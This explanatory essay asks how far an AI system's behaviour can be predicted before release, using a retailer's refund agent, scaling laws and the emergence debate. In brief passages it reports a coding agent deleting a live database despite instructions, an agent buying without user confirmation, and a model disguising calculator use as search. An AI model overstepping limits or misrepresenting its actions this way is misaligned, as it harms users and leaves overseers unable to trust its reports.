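# How far the behaviour of an AI system can be predicted before it is released

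## What there is to predict about an AI system

The predictability of an AI system is the extent to which somebody can say in advance what the system will do. This matters most just before release, when a company has built the system but nobody relies on it yet. By then the developers know some of what it will do and could find out more with enough work, but some researchers argue that they have no way of finding out the rest. How much they can predict depends on how the system works and on what they are trying to predict, since predicting the wording of one reply is different from predicting an error rate.

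### From training data to a reply

Most of the systems at issue contain a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of development. Developers first gather and clean an enormous quantity of text. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an algorithm improves these predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can forecast the average error of the predictions from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates error to the model's size, its data and the computing used. In post-training, they refine the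 model with examples of good answers and rewards for desirable outputs, alternating between refining and testing until it meets their specifications. Nobody can simply read off from the resulting vast set of weights how the model will treat a given customer, so predicting its behaviour relies mostly on watching it work.

A language model produces a reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings it sometimes picks less probable ones. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when two small models were run repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, almost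 every run gave a new reply.

Even at temperature zero, where replies to the same prompt should be identical, they can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the differences to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of addition can slightly change the sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Occasionally a tiny difference changes which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the replies diverge from there. The company asked an open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as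 "New York City".

When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies came out the same. The new code was slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, its faster version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. So some of the variation between runs comes from a company's choice to use faster software, and the rest comes from its choice to run the model at a higher temperature.

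### Systems, agents and the tests before release

Customers usually use a model as part of a system, in which developers have combined it with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a database. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there.

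Because agents act, their errors can cause direct harm as well as mislead people. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents had looked capable in internal assessments.

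Suppose a large retailer is about to release a customer-service assistant, an AI agent that can look up orders, change deliveries and issue refunds under a written refund policy. It will handle 10 million conversations a month.

Before release, the retailer and the developer of the underlying model will run evaluations, meaning organised tests of any kind. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that comes close to the retailer's needs, with 507 tasks from retail, hotel booking, car insurance and staff support. The agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model, works on made-up records, and passes only if the records end in the right state with nothing else disturbed.

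Red-teamers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour, for instance by posing as a customer with a forged receipt. A successful attempt shows that a failure can happen, but gives very little evidence of how often ordinary customers will trigger it. Some developers also replay old conversations with the new model to see what it would have answered.

Finally, a company may run a limited trial with its own staff or a small share of its customers. Such a trial is already a small deployment, because deployment means putting a system to real use, inside or outside the company. A wrong refund during the trial costs real money.

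### What a system can do and what it tends to do

These tests measure capabilities, which are what a system can do when it is made to try, and propensities, which are what it tends to do in given circumstances. The assistant may have the capability to apply the refund policy correctly but not the propensity to do so when a customer is shouting and a refund would end the conversation.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard formula from the theory of exams:

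P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity there can be too much as well as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

This time θ is the strength of the propensity, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve is hill-shaped, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the sure $10, so both miss the best option, the even chance of $30, however good they are at arithmetic.

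In their experiments, propensities measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. But the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other, and one of the four propensities was a preference for red over blue. It is less clear how well the method works on the milder propensities of an ordinary product.

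Good capability scores give little reassurance about propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure would use dangerous tools, found the two largely unconnected. Capability tests also provide stronger evidence when a system passes than when it fails. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from showing it successfully. If the assistant handles a complicated refund correctly, it has the capability, but if it fails, it may lack the capability or the testers may have worded the request badly.

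### Five questions about one assistant

There are at least five things the retailer might want to predict.

| What to predict | The question about the assistant |
|---|---|
| The exact reply to one request | What words will it send to a customer who writes that a parcel is late and asks for the money back? |
| Success on one task | Will it refund the right item on this customer's order and alter nothing else? |
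| The rate of a failure over many uses | In how many of next month's 10 million conversations will it grant a refund that the policy forbids? |
| A kind of behaviour nobody listed | Will it do something wrong that nobody at the company thought of testing for? |
| Effects on the world | Over the next year, will refund fraud against the retailer rise or fall? |

With ordinary sampling, the exact reply usually can't be predicted, but this matters little to the retailer because many different wordings would serve the customer equally well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that people use such systems partly because their output is original, and proposes predicting whether a result will be valid (for example, correct or safe) instead of predicting the full behaviour.

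Success on a single task is more interesting to predict than average success, because two systems with similar averages can differ greatly on individual tasks. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, and Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the model would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of the tasks. It did so on 47.5%. For nearly half the tasks, someone who had seen these results could therefore predict the next attempt with some confidence. On the remaining tasks, the model succeeded in about 36% of attempts.

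Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It passed all 20 attempts on only 10.9% of the tasks and failed all 20 on a similar share. On the remaining tasks, close to four in five, the figures imply an average success rate of about 52%, although the rate will differ from task to task. Some of the variation between attempts at the same task comes from the simulated customer, whose phrasing also changes, but real customers vary their phrasing too.

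Rabanser and colleagues stress that an average success rate cannot show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. They measure this consistency by taking the success rate p on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. The score is 1 for an agent that, on each task, either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time on every task.

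The irreducible uncertainty of an outcome is the part that stays random even for the best possible predictor, so better forecasting can't remove it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecaster gives heads a 70% chance before every toss and still has an average squared error of 0.21, where a perfect forecast would score 0.

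The rate of a failure over many uses can be predictable even when the result of a single use is not. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but the average of 10,000 throws will be between 3.467 and 3.533 about 95% of the time. Language models show the same pattern. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The number of valid cases changed from run to run for 10 of the requirements, but the overall success rate stayed close to 96%.

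Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a month and wrongly grants a refund in 10 of every 100,000. It will then grant 1,000 wrong refunds a month on average. If the conversations are independent, chance alone will rarely move the monthly total below 940 or above 1,060, even though no one can predict which customers will get the money.

The prediction depends on the assistant's error rate, which the retailer has to estimate from tests because it can't be worked out in advance like the odds of a symmetrical die. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts of this kind with what happened after release, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a forecast of 1,000 wrong refunds were off by that much, the true figure would be about 670 or 1,500, a much wider range than luck alone produces. The errors may also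 not be independent, since a trick for extracting refunds could spread among customers and cause many errors at once.

A die also has six known faces, but the retailer has no complete list of what its assistant might do. It can estimate the rate of forbidden refunds because somebody thought to check for them. OpenAI found one of its models using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a behaviour it named "calculator hacking". An evaluation that counted only rude replies and wrong refunds would have missed this, however many conversations it covered.

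An AI system's effects on the world also depend on how people use it and respond to it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers became 19% slower on complex tasks when they used an AI assistant, though they believed it made them more productive. A score for the assistant's code could not have shown the slowdown or the mistaken belief. Similarly, the retailer might know its assistant's error rate with last month's customers almost exactly and still misjudge next year's fraud, because fraudsters will study the assistant once it is released and change what they ask.

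## Known, knowable with effort, unknowable: the three categories defined

Some of the retailer's five questions have answers that somebody already has, some have answers that testing could supply, and some may have no answer until customers start using the assistant. The three categories are defined as follows:

- A behaviour is *known* if a stated party can already predict it to a stated accuracy without further testing.
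- It is *knowable with effort* if that party could predict it to that accuracy before release, at a stated, affordable cost in tests, access, computing and time.
- It is *unknowable before deployment* if no affordable work done before release would predict it to that accuracy, because a proof rules the prediction out, the cost is out of reach, or the facts it depends on do not yet exist.

The category also depends on who is making the prediction, how accurate it must be, when it is needed and how much they can spend. If the developer of the underlying model has already tried thousands of forged receipts on it, the developer knows roughly how often a forgery works, but the retailer would have to ask or run the tests again. The retailer may already be sure that fewer than one conversation in 100 will end in a forbidden refund, but it would need far more testing to tell a rate of 10 in 100,000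 from a rate of 15 in 100,000. A three-month trial is no help if the launch is six weeks away, and a test that a large retailer can easily pay for might bankrupt a small shop. The claim that nobody can predict what an AI system will do is therefore too vague to check unless it specifies all four.

How much effort is reasonable depends partly on what is at stake. In *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher calls ignorance "vincible" when a person could overcome it with reasonable effort, and he expects more effort when other people's well-being depends on the answer. By that standard, a hospital should test its AI assistant for longer than a retailer that risks only some wrong refunds, even if both have the same budget.

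### Measuring unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* offers a measure of unpredictability that has the budget built in. For a single use of a system it is:

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)], taking the minimum over all p̂ in F_b

Here i is the request, s is the system and u is the user. V is how good the result will be, for instance 1 for a correct refund and 0 for a wrong one, and v is its actual value. The predictor p̂ is a person or program that uses i, s and u to give a probability for each possible value of V. F_b is the set of predictors available within a budget b, which can limit computing, memory, time or data. S is a penalty for the gap between the forecast and the result, and E averages that penalty over the requests, systems and users that occur and over any chance in the results. The minimum is taken over F_b, so Q is the smallest average penalty that any predictor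 within the budget can achieve. A fuller version of the formula replaces the single request with the whole history of use so far, and V with a result some time ahead, which suits questions such as how much fraud there will be next year.

A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the average loss is

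p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² comes from the forecaster's error and is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible uncertainty, which no amount of effort can remove. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, this second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The three categories depend on the loss someone is willing to accept. The behaviour is known if a predictor they already have achieves that loss, knowable with effort if they could get such a predictor within their budget, and unknowable before deployment otherwise. For example, single tosses of the coin are unknowable to anyone who requires a loss below 0.21.

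The Brier score has two weaknesses for a company about to release a system. The score should be averaged over the requests customers will send, but before release the company has only its test requests. It also barely separates good forecasts of rare failures from bad ones. If the assistant grants a forbidden refund in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a forecaster who always predicts "no failure" gets an average penalty of only 0.0001, almost exactly the same as a forecaster who knows the true rate. For a forecast of a rate, it makes more sense to state the accuracy directly, for example as within a factor of two of the true rate.

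### What a larger budget buys

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the measure with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. Each has an average success of 62.5% on journeys that vary in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. Assume for simplicity that each journey either succeeds or fails. A passenger who knows only the average will forecast 62.5% before every trip and have an average loss of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23, with any of the cars.

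If the passenger can also look at a map, car A becomes much easier to predict, because its success depends on how winding the road is. Car B's success depends on the fog, and predicting cars C and D requires information about both road and fog. For cars E and F, simple curves based on road and fog don't help. A more complicated predictor might find a pattern in their failures, or there may be no pattern. The passenger can't tell which is true just from failing to find one, so a failed attempt at prediction is weak evidence that a behaviour is unknowable.

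The averages are equal, but the owner of car A can keep it off the roads where it fails, while the owner of car F takes the same risk on every trip.

Real systems show the same effect. In an experiment that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports, Burnell and colleagues tried to predict which AI agents would succeed at which navigation tasks in a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. They gave their predictors more and more to work with:

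| What the forecaster used | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The commonest outcome, forecast with certainty every time | 0.453 |
| The average success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own average success rate | 0.176 |
| The agent's identity and three features of the task | 0.154 |
| The agent's identity and every recorded feature of the task | 0.148 |

The largest drop came from stating a probability instead of a certainty. Knowing which agent was competing also helped a lot, as did knowing the size, distance and position of the reward. All the other features together improved the score by only 0.006. The remaining 0.148 may be due to chance or to a pattern that this kind of predictor can't detect.

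The same arithmetic applies to the customer-service tests by Li and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, so a forecaster who knew only that figure would lose about 0.22 per attempt. A forecaster who also knew which tasks the model passed 20 times out of 20 could forecast certain success on those and a 36% chance on the rest, which would reduce the loss to about 0.12. (That figure is slightly too low, because 20 successes in a row don't guarantee a 21st.) Collecting this record took 507 × 20 = 10,140 test runs.

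A company will sometimes prefer a less accurate forecast because it costs less. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes another experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict which data-formatting tasks the early language model GPT-3 would get wrong. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better guide, but it was available only after running GPT-3. When the researchers rejected tasks that the small program gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

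Having the right information also doesn't guarantee a good prediction. In later work, Zhou and colleagues found that people's ratings of a question's difficulty are a good guide to where language models go wrong, but that people didn't make good use of these ratings when they tried to spot the models' errors.

### Three senses of "unknowable"

The strictest reason for calling something unknowable is a proof that it can't be known. In *The Unknown and The Unknowable* (1997), the computer scientist Joseph Traub gives the example of Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell in advance whether an idealised computer will ever halt with the right answer. Traub stresses that such proofs exist only in mathematics, and that a theorem about arithmetic doesn't show that a scientific question has no answer. But computer programs are mathematical objects, so theorems do apply to them. Rice's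 theorem, for example, rules out any general procedure for deciding what programs will do, though it may still be possible to predict what a particular program will do.

A prediction can take too much computation or testing to be feasible, even when no theorem rules it out. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, so nobody will ever test the model on all of them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system with no randomness has an unpredictability of zero, by the paper's measure, if every computable predictor is allowed, but that finding the perfect predictor would usually be intractable.

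A problem judged unknowable in this sense can later be solved. Traub's example was protein folding. In 1997 the most powerful supercomputers couldn't simulate it, and theory suggested that the general problem was intractable. Since then AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, has predicted the folded shapes of a great many proteins without simulating the folding. Traub had suggested that the theory might be too pessimistic because evolution selected natural proteins for ease of folding, so they may be much easier than the general case. Similarly, an AI system that seems too complex to predict may turn out to be predictable, either because the cases people care about are easier than the worst case or because there is a shortcut to the answer.

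A prediction can also depend on facts that do not yet exist. No study of the assistant will reveal a scam that a fraudster has not yet thought of, or the result of a future random draw that decides between two possible replies. Rescher counts the toss of a coin as a case of inevitable ignorance. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a similar difficulty with self-driving vehicles. Nobody can fully specify the conditions such a vehicle will meet, and those conditions can change after the designers have finished. In these cases, spending more money before release helps little, but waiting may settle the question.

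Sometimes people cannot know a fact because they lack a concept it depends on. Rescher remarks that Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, because nobody at the time had the concept of tungsten. A company can be in the same position if its AI assistant misbehaves in a way that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

### Unpredictable, unexplainable and random

An AI system can be easy to explain even when its mistakes are hard to predict. People often miss this because they call AI systems unpredictable on the grounds that nobody can explain how they reach their answers. Suppose the retailer replaced its assistant with a program that refuses every refund. Anyone could explain the program, but predicting which refusals will be *wrong* would mean applying the entire refund policy to every order, which is the job the program was supposed to do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*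 makes this argument about a classifier that always gives the same label. Conversely, the forecasters in the Animal-AI experiment predicted success fairly well from the distance to the reward without explaining how any agent worked.

Randomness is a separate property from unpredictability. The average of 10,000 throws of a fair die is easy to predict, even though each throw is random. A program with no randomness may still be impossible to predict in practice, because working out its result could take as much computing as running it.

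A predictable system is also not necessarily a good one, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. In the Animal-AI competition, the agent Sparklemotion was more accurate than the agent Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and a cautious user might reasonably choose Juohmaru. The retailer could likewise be better off with a less accurate but more predictable assistant if staff can take over the cases where they expect it to fail.

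### Knight, Gomory and Rumsfeld

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. *The Known, the Unknown, and the Unknowable in Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Doherty and Herring, 2010) restates it: risk means that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, while uncertainty means that only the outcomes are known. The next throw of a fair die is a case of risk because the odds are known, even though nobody can predict the result. The assistant's rate of forbidden refunds is a case of uncertainty before testing and close to a case of risk afterwards. "Knowable with effort" covers the uncertainty that somebody has the resources to turn into risk.

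These three categories most closely resemble those of Ralph Gomory, a mathematician and former head of research at IBM, who published "The Known, the Unknown and the Unknowable" in *Scientific American* in 1995. In *Thinking About Science*, he writes that schools teach what is known but "we almost never learn about what is unknowable". Traub explains that Gomory's unknown may someday become known, while his unknowable never will. "Unknowable before deployment" is a weaker claim because it applies only until the system is deployed. Similarly, next year's fraud is unknowable today but will be in the accounts in 18 months.

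Gomory thought artificial things are generally simpler than natural ones and so easier to predict, but he made an exception for software. The blog post *The Known, the Unknown, the Unknowable* (2007) quotes him as writing that large programs, as people expand and amend them, "can and do behave in disturbing and unpredictable ways".

Diebold and his co-authors adapted Gomory's scheme for finance. They use "unknowable" for events that nobody can identify in advance, such as the surge of legal claims over asbestos, and they note that such an event moves to the "unknown" category once it has happened. They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and advise firms to move them by investing in better data and theory. A retailer also moves the boundaries when it pays for tests.

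Donald Rumsfeld, in *Known and Unknown*, explains the distinction he made famous as US Secretary of Defense in 2002. Known unknowns are gaps in our knowledge we are aware of, and unknown unknowns are gaps we are not aware of. His scheme is about awareness, whereas the three categories here are about whether anybody can close the gap, so his categories don't correspond to these. The refund error rate and next year's fraud are both known unknowns for the retailer, but it can measure only the error rate before release. And an unknown unknown may be easy to discover if somebody reads enough of the assistant's conversations.

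The economist John Kay treats Rumsfeld's distinction as the same as Knight's, but under Knight's uncertainty people can still list what might happen. The retailer can run tests to estimate the probabilities of the outcomes on its list, but nobody will think to write a test for an outcome that is missing from it.

Rumsfeld picked up the phrase while on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Members worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it wasn't happening, which led to wrong judgements about other countries' missiles. The same mistake is easy to make with AI tests. If testers haven't seen the assistant leak a customer's address, that is reassuring only to the extent that they looked in the right places.

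### Unknowable or undisclosed

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suspects that talk of the unknowable is often convenient for companies. In her abstract for Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she says AI companies blur "epistemic uncertainty", meaning what more research could reveal, with "stochastic uncertainty", meaning what is inherently unknowable, in "a conflation that presents strategic opacity as technical inevitability". She calls the practice algorithmic agnotology, after historian Robert Proctor's word for the deliberate production of ignorance. In an earlier lecture she compared it with the efforts of tobacco and fossil fuel companies to spread doubt, according to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies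 can offset AI’s agnotology* (2025).

A company can keep a lot of information to itself. *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, an online summary of another of Nelson's talks, mentions unpublished research, red-team findings and internal monitoring logs. The late social scientist Steve Rayner used the term "unknown knowns" for things that people know and won't admit to knowing. According to *Unknown Knowns* in Issues in Science and Technology, he considered them the category missing from Rumsfeld's list.

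The definitions here apply relative to a named party, so they can separate the cases that worry Nelson. If the developer has measured how often forged receipts fool its model and hasn't told anyone, the result is known to the developer and *undisclosed* to the retailer. If the developer could have measured it but didn't, the result is knowable with effort, and nobody knows it. The tobacco comparison fits the first case better than the second. Nelson recognises both. In her essay *Field Theory* (2026), she traces opacity partly to commercial decisions to release systems that are "not fully understood", and accepts that developers may fail to anticipate some outputs.

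Her own two terms are less helpful for sorting these cases. A random process can have a measurable rate, so the random draw involved in replies is a bad excuse for a developer not to know how often the assistant will grant forbidden refunds. Calling stochastic uncertainty "inherently unknowable" makes that excuse sound better than it is. Next year's fraud fits neither term well, because fraudsters don't choose their methods at random, but research done today can't fully reveal what they will choose.

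Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a working trick for extracting refunds, for example, would help people who want to use it. That is a reason to call the trick undisclosed rather than unknowable, and perhaps to show it to the retailer in private. A developer who claims that a behaviour is unknowable should be able to say whether the obstacle is a proof that it can't be predicted, the effort required or a missing fact. If the obstacle is effort, outsiders can ask how much is needed and whether the developer's own staff have already done the work.

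### Sorting the retailer's questions

The exact reply to a future customer is normally unknowable before deployment, because neither the customer's message nor the random draw exists yet. But if testers fix the message in advance and run the model at temperature zero on inference software like the version Thinking Machines rewrote, one run shows the reply that every later run will give.

Whether the assistant will succeed on a particular order is knowable with effort for many kinds of order, if the retailer can run similar orders repeatedly beforehand. How many kinds depends on how accurate the retailer wants the forecasts to be. Forecasts like those made from Claude Opus 5's test record, which have an average Brier score of about 0.12 (lower is better), would satisfy a retailer that accepts 0.15 but not one that wants 0.05. It's unclear how much of the gap between 0.12 and 0.05 better forecasting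 could close.

The rate of forbidden refunds is also knowable with effort, at least roughly. OpenAI's median forecast of this kind was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to decide how much money to set aside for wrong refunds, but not to choose between two assistants whose rates differ by 10%. Rarer failures take more tests to observe even once, so at some level of rarity testing becomes too expensive. That level depends on how much a company should spend, which people can reasonably disagree about.

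Kinds of behaviour that nobody listed are the hardest to place in the three categories. Rescher distinguishes knowing that *something* has a property from knowing *which* thing has it. The retailer can be almost certain that its assistant will do something unlisted over 10 million conversations, and still be unable to name an example. Some of these behaviours are knowable with effort, because staff would find them by reading enough test conversations without looking only for listed behaviours. Others depend on situations that haven't arisen yet. Nobody can say how many there are of each kind, because counting them would require a complete list.

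Next year's refund fraud is mostly unknowable before deployment, because it depends on what fraudsters decide after they have seen the assistant. Still, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that long-range trends are easier to see at a larger scale, so the retailer may be able to forecast its total losses more accurately than the losses from any one scam. Before release, it can also work out what a particular trick would cost if 1,000 customers tried it, though it can't yet know how many will.

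## Predicting what a model will be able to do

Developers can forecast a language model's average error at predicting text before they train it, which makes this error the strongest candidate for something they know in advance. Forecasting is useful to them because the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat. Once the model exists, they can measure its error and run it on benchmarks. Forecasts of capability therefore matter most to people who have to plan around a model that doesn't exist yet, such as a retailer deciding whether to launch its assistant now or wait for the developer's next model.

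### How a scaling law works

Researchers call this average error the loss. For each token of a test text, the model gives a probability p to the actual next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 0.1 would have a loss of about 2.3.

The best-known formula for forecasting the loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

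L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms follow a power law, so multiplying N by 10 divides the second term by 10^α, however large the model already is.

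To find the five constants, researchers train many small models on different amounts of text, measure each one's loss, and search for the values that fit best. They then put in the N and D of the model they plan to build. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and fitted the formula again:

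L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With 20 tokens of training data per parameter, roughly the best ratio according to this fit, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.96 |

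Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the model in each row needs about 100 times as much as the one above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18.

Besiroglu's team redid the fit because the original constants looked wrong. The software searching for them had stopped too early, and the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original and corrected constants give almost the same predictions for small models but different ones for large models. Both give a loss of 2.53 for the model with 1 billion parameters. For the one with 100 billion, the original constants give 1.90 instead of 1.96, which is a large difference when size and data together account for only 0.14 of the loss.

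The formula may also fail when forecasting runs that use far more computing than those it was fitted to. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to only the runs in Hoffmann's data that used less computing, then used it to forecast those that used more, the largest of which took 50 times as much as any run in the fit. The formula had matched the full data well, but these forecasts were clearly less accurate. Their own formula, which simulates training in simplified form, did better at up to 1,000 times the computing, though they tested it only on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

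OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a famous success with a much larger model. The company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using partial results, and the final loss fell almost exactly on the predicted curve. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and computing secret, so only the company had the information needed to make this forecast.

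### From average error to particular abilities

A forecast that the next model's loss will be 1.96 doesn't show a retailer whether the model will be able to read a receipt or add up an order. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that developers could forecast the loss but not specific abilities like these. One of their examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The scores of Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter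 version scored 60%.

A model's loss can be easier to predict than its specific abilities because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. Addition problems make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from very bad to good at them while its loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

They also thought this combination encouraged companies to build models whose effects they couldn't foresee. Being able to predict a model's loss makes a large investment less risky, even if the developer doesn't know which abilities the model will have.

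### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of such cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their argument has three steps:

1. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance, while large ones do far better.
2. Anyone who extended the small models' scores would therefore have predicted that the large model would fail.
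3. So nobody can forecast these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models, and further scaling may bring more of them.

When performance on a task stays flat as models grow, experts can misread the reason. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

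*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) disputed the third step. It accepted that the scores jump, but attributed many of the jumps to how researchers had scored the answers. If a sum counts as right only when every digit is right, a model can improve for a long time without its score changing.

Suppose that six models of increasing size attempt sums with ten-digit answers, and that a mistake on one digit makes a mistake on the next no more likely. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

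| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily. In a test of 100 sums, the first two models would each most likely score zero, and a forecaster who saw only those scores would have no trend to extend. A forecaster who had also counted correct digits could have predicted the later scores.

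GPT-3's skill at addition may also have improved gradually as the model grew. If its answers had three digits and its mistakes were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. That is still a big improvement, but it no longer looks sudden over a thirtyfold increase in size. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern when they gave models credit for each correct digit.

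Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They checked six of their tasks and found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores were still at chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where answers can't be partly right. It also didn't let them predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

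Later work has supported the existence of emergent abilities on some tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, but still found no improvement until training loss fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects to the criteria Schaeffer's team used to identify jumps. Under those criteria, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not show emergence.

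*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to do addition several times over, with only the random numbers used in training changed between runs. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even when scored on a continuous scale. In such a case, a forecast made before training can at best give the probability that the ability will appear.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. This explanation helps a forecaster only if they find the gradual measure before the jump happens, which requires having thought of the task and written down the correct answers. The retailer still cares about the jump itself, because a refund with nine correct digits out of ten is a wrong refund. A threshold in the loss is less of a problem once some model has crossed it. If the next model is similar enough, its developer can forecast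 its loss and check which side of the threshold it will fall on.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

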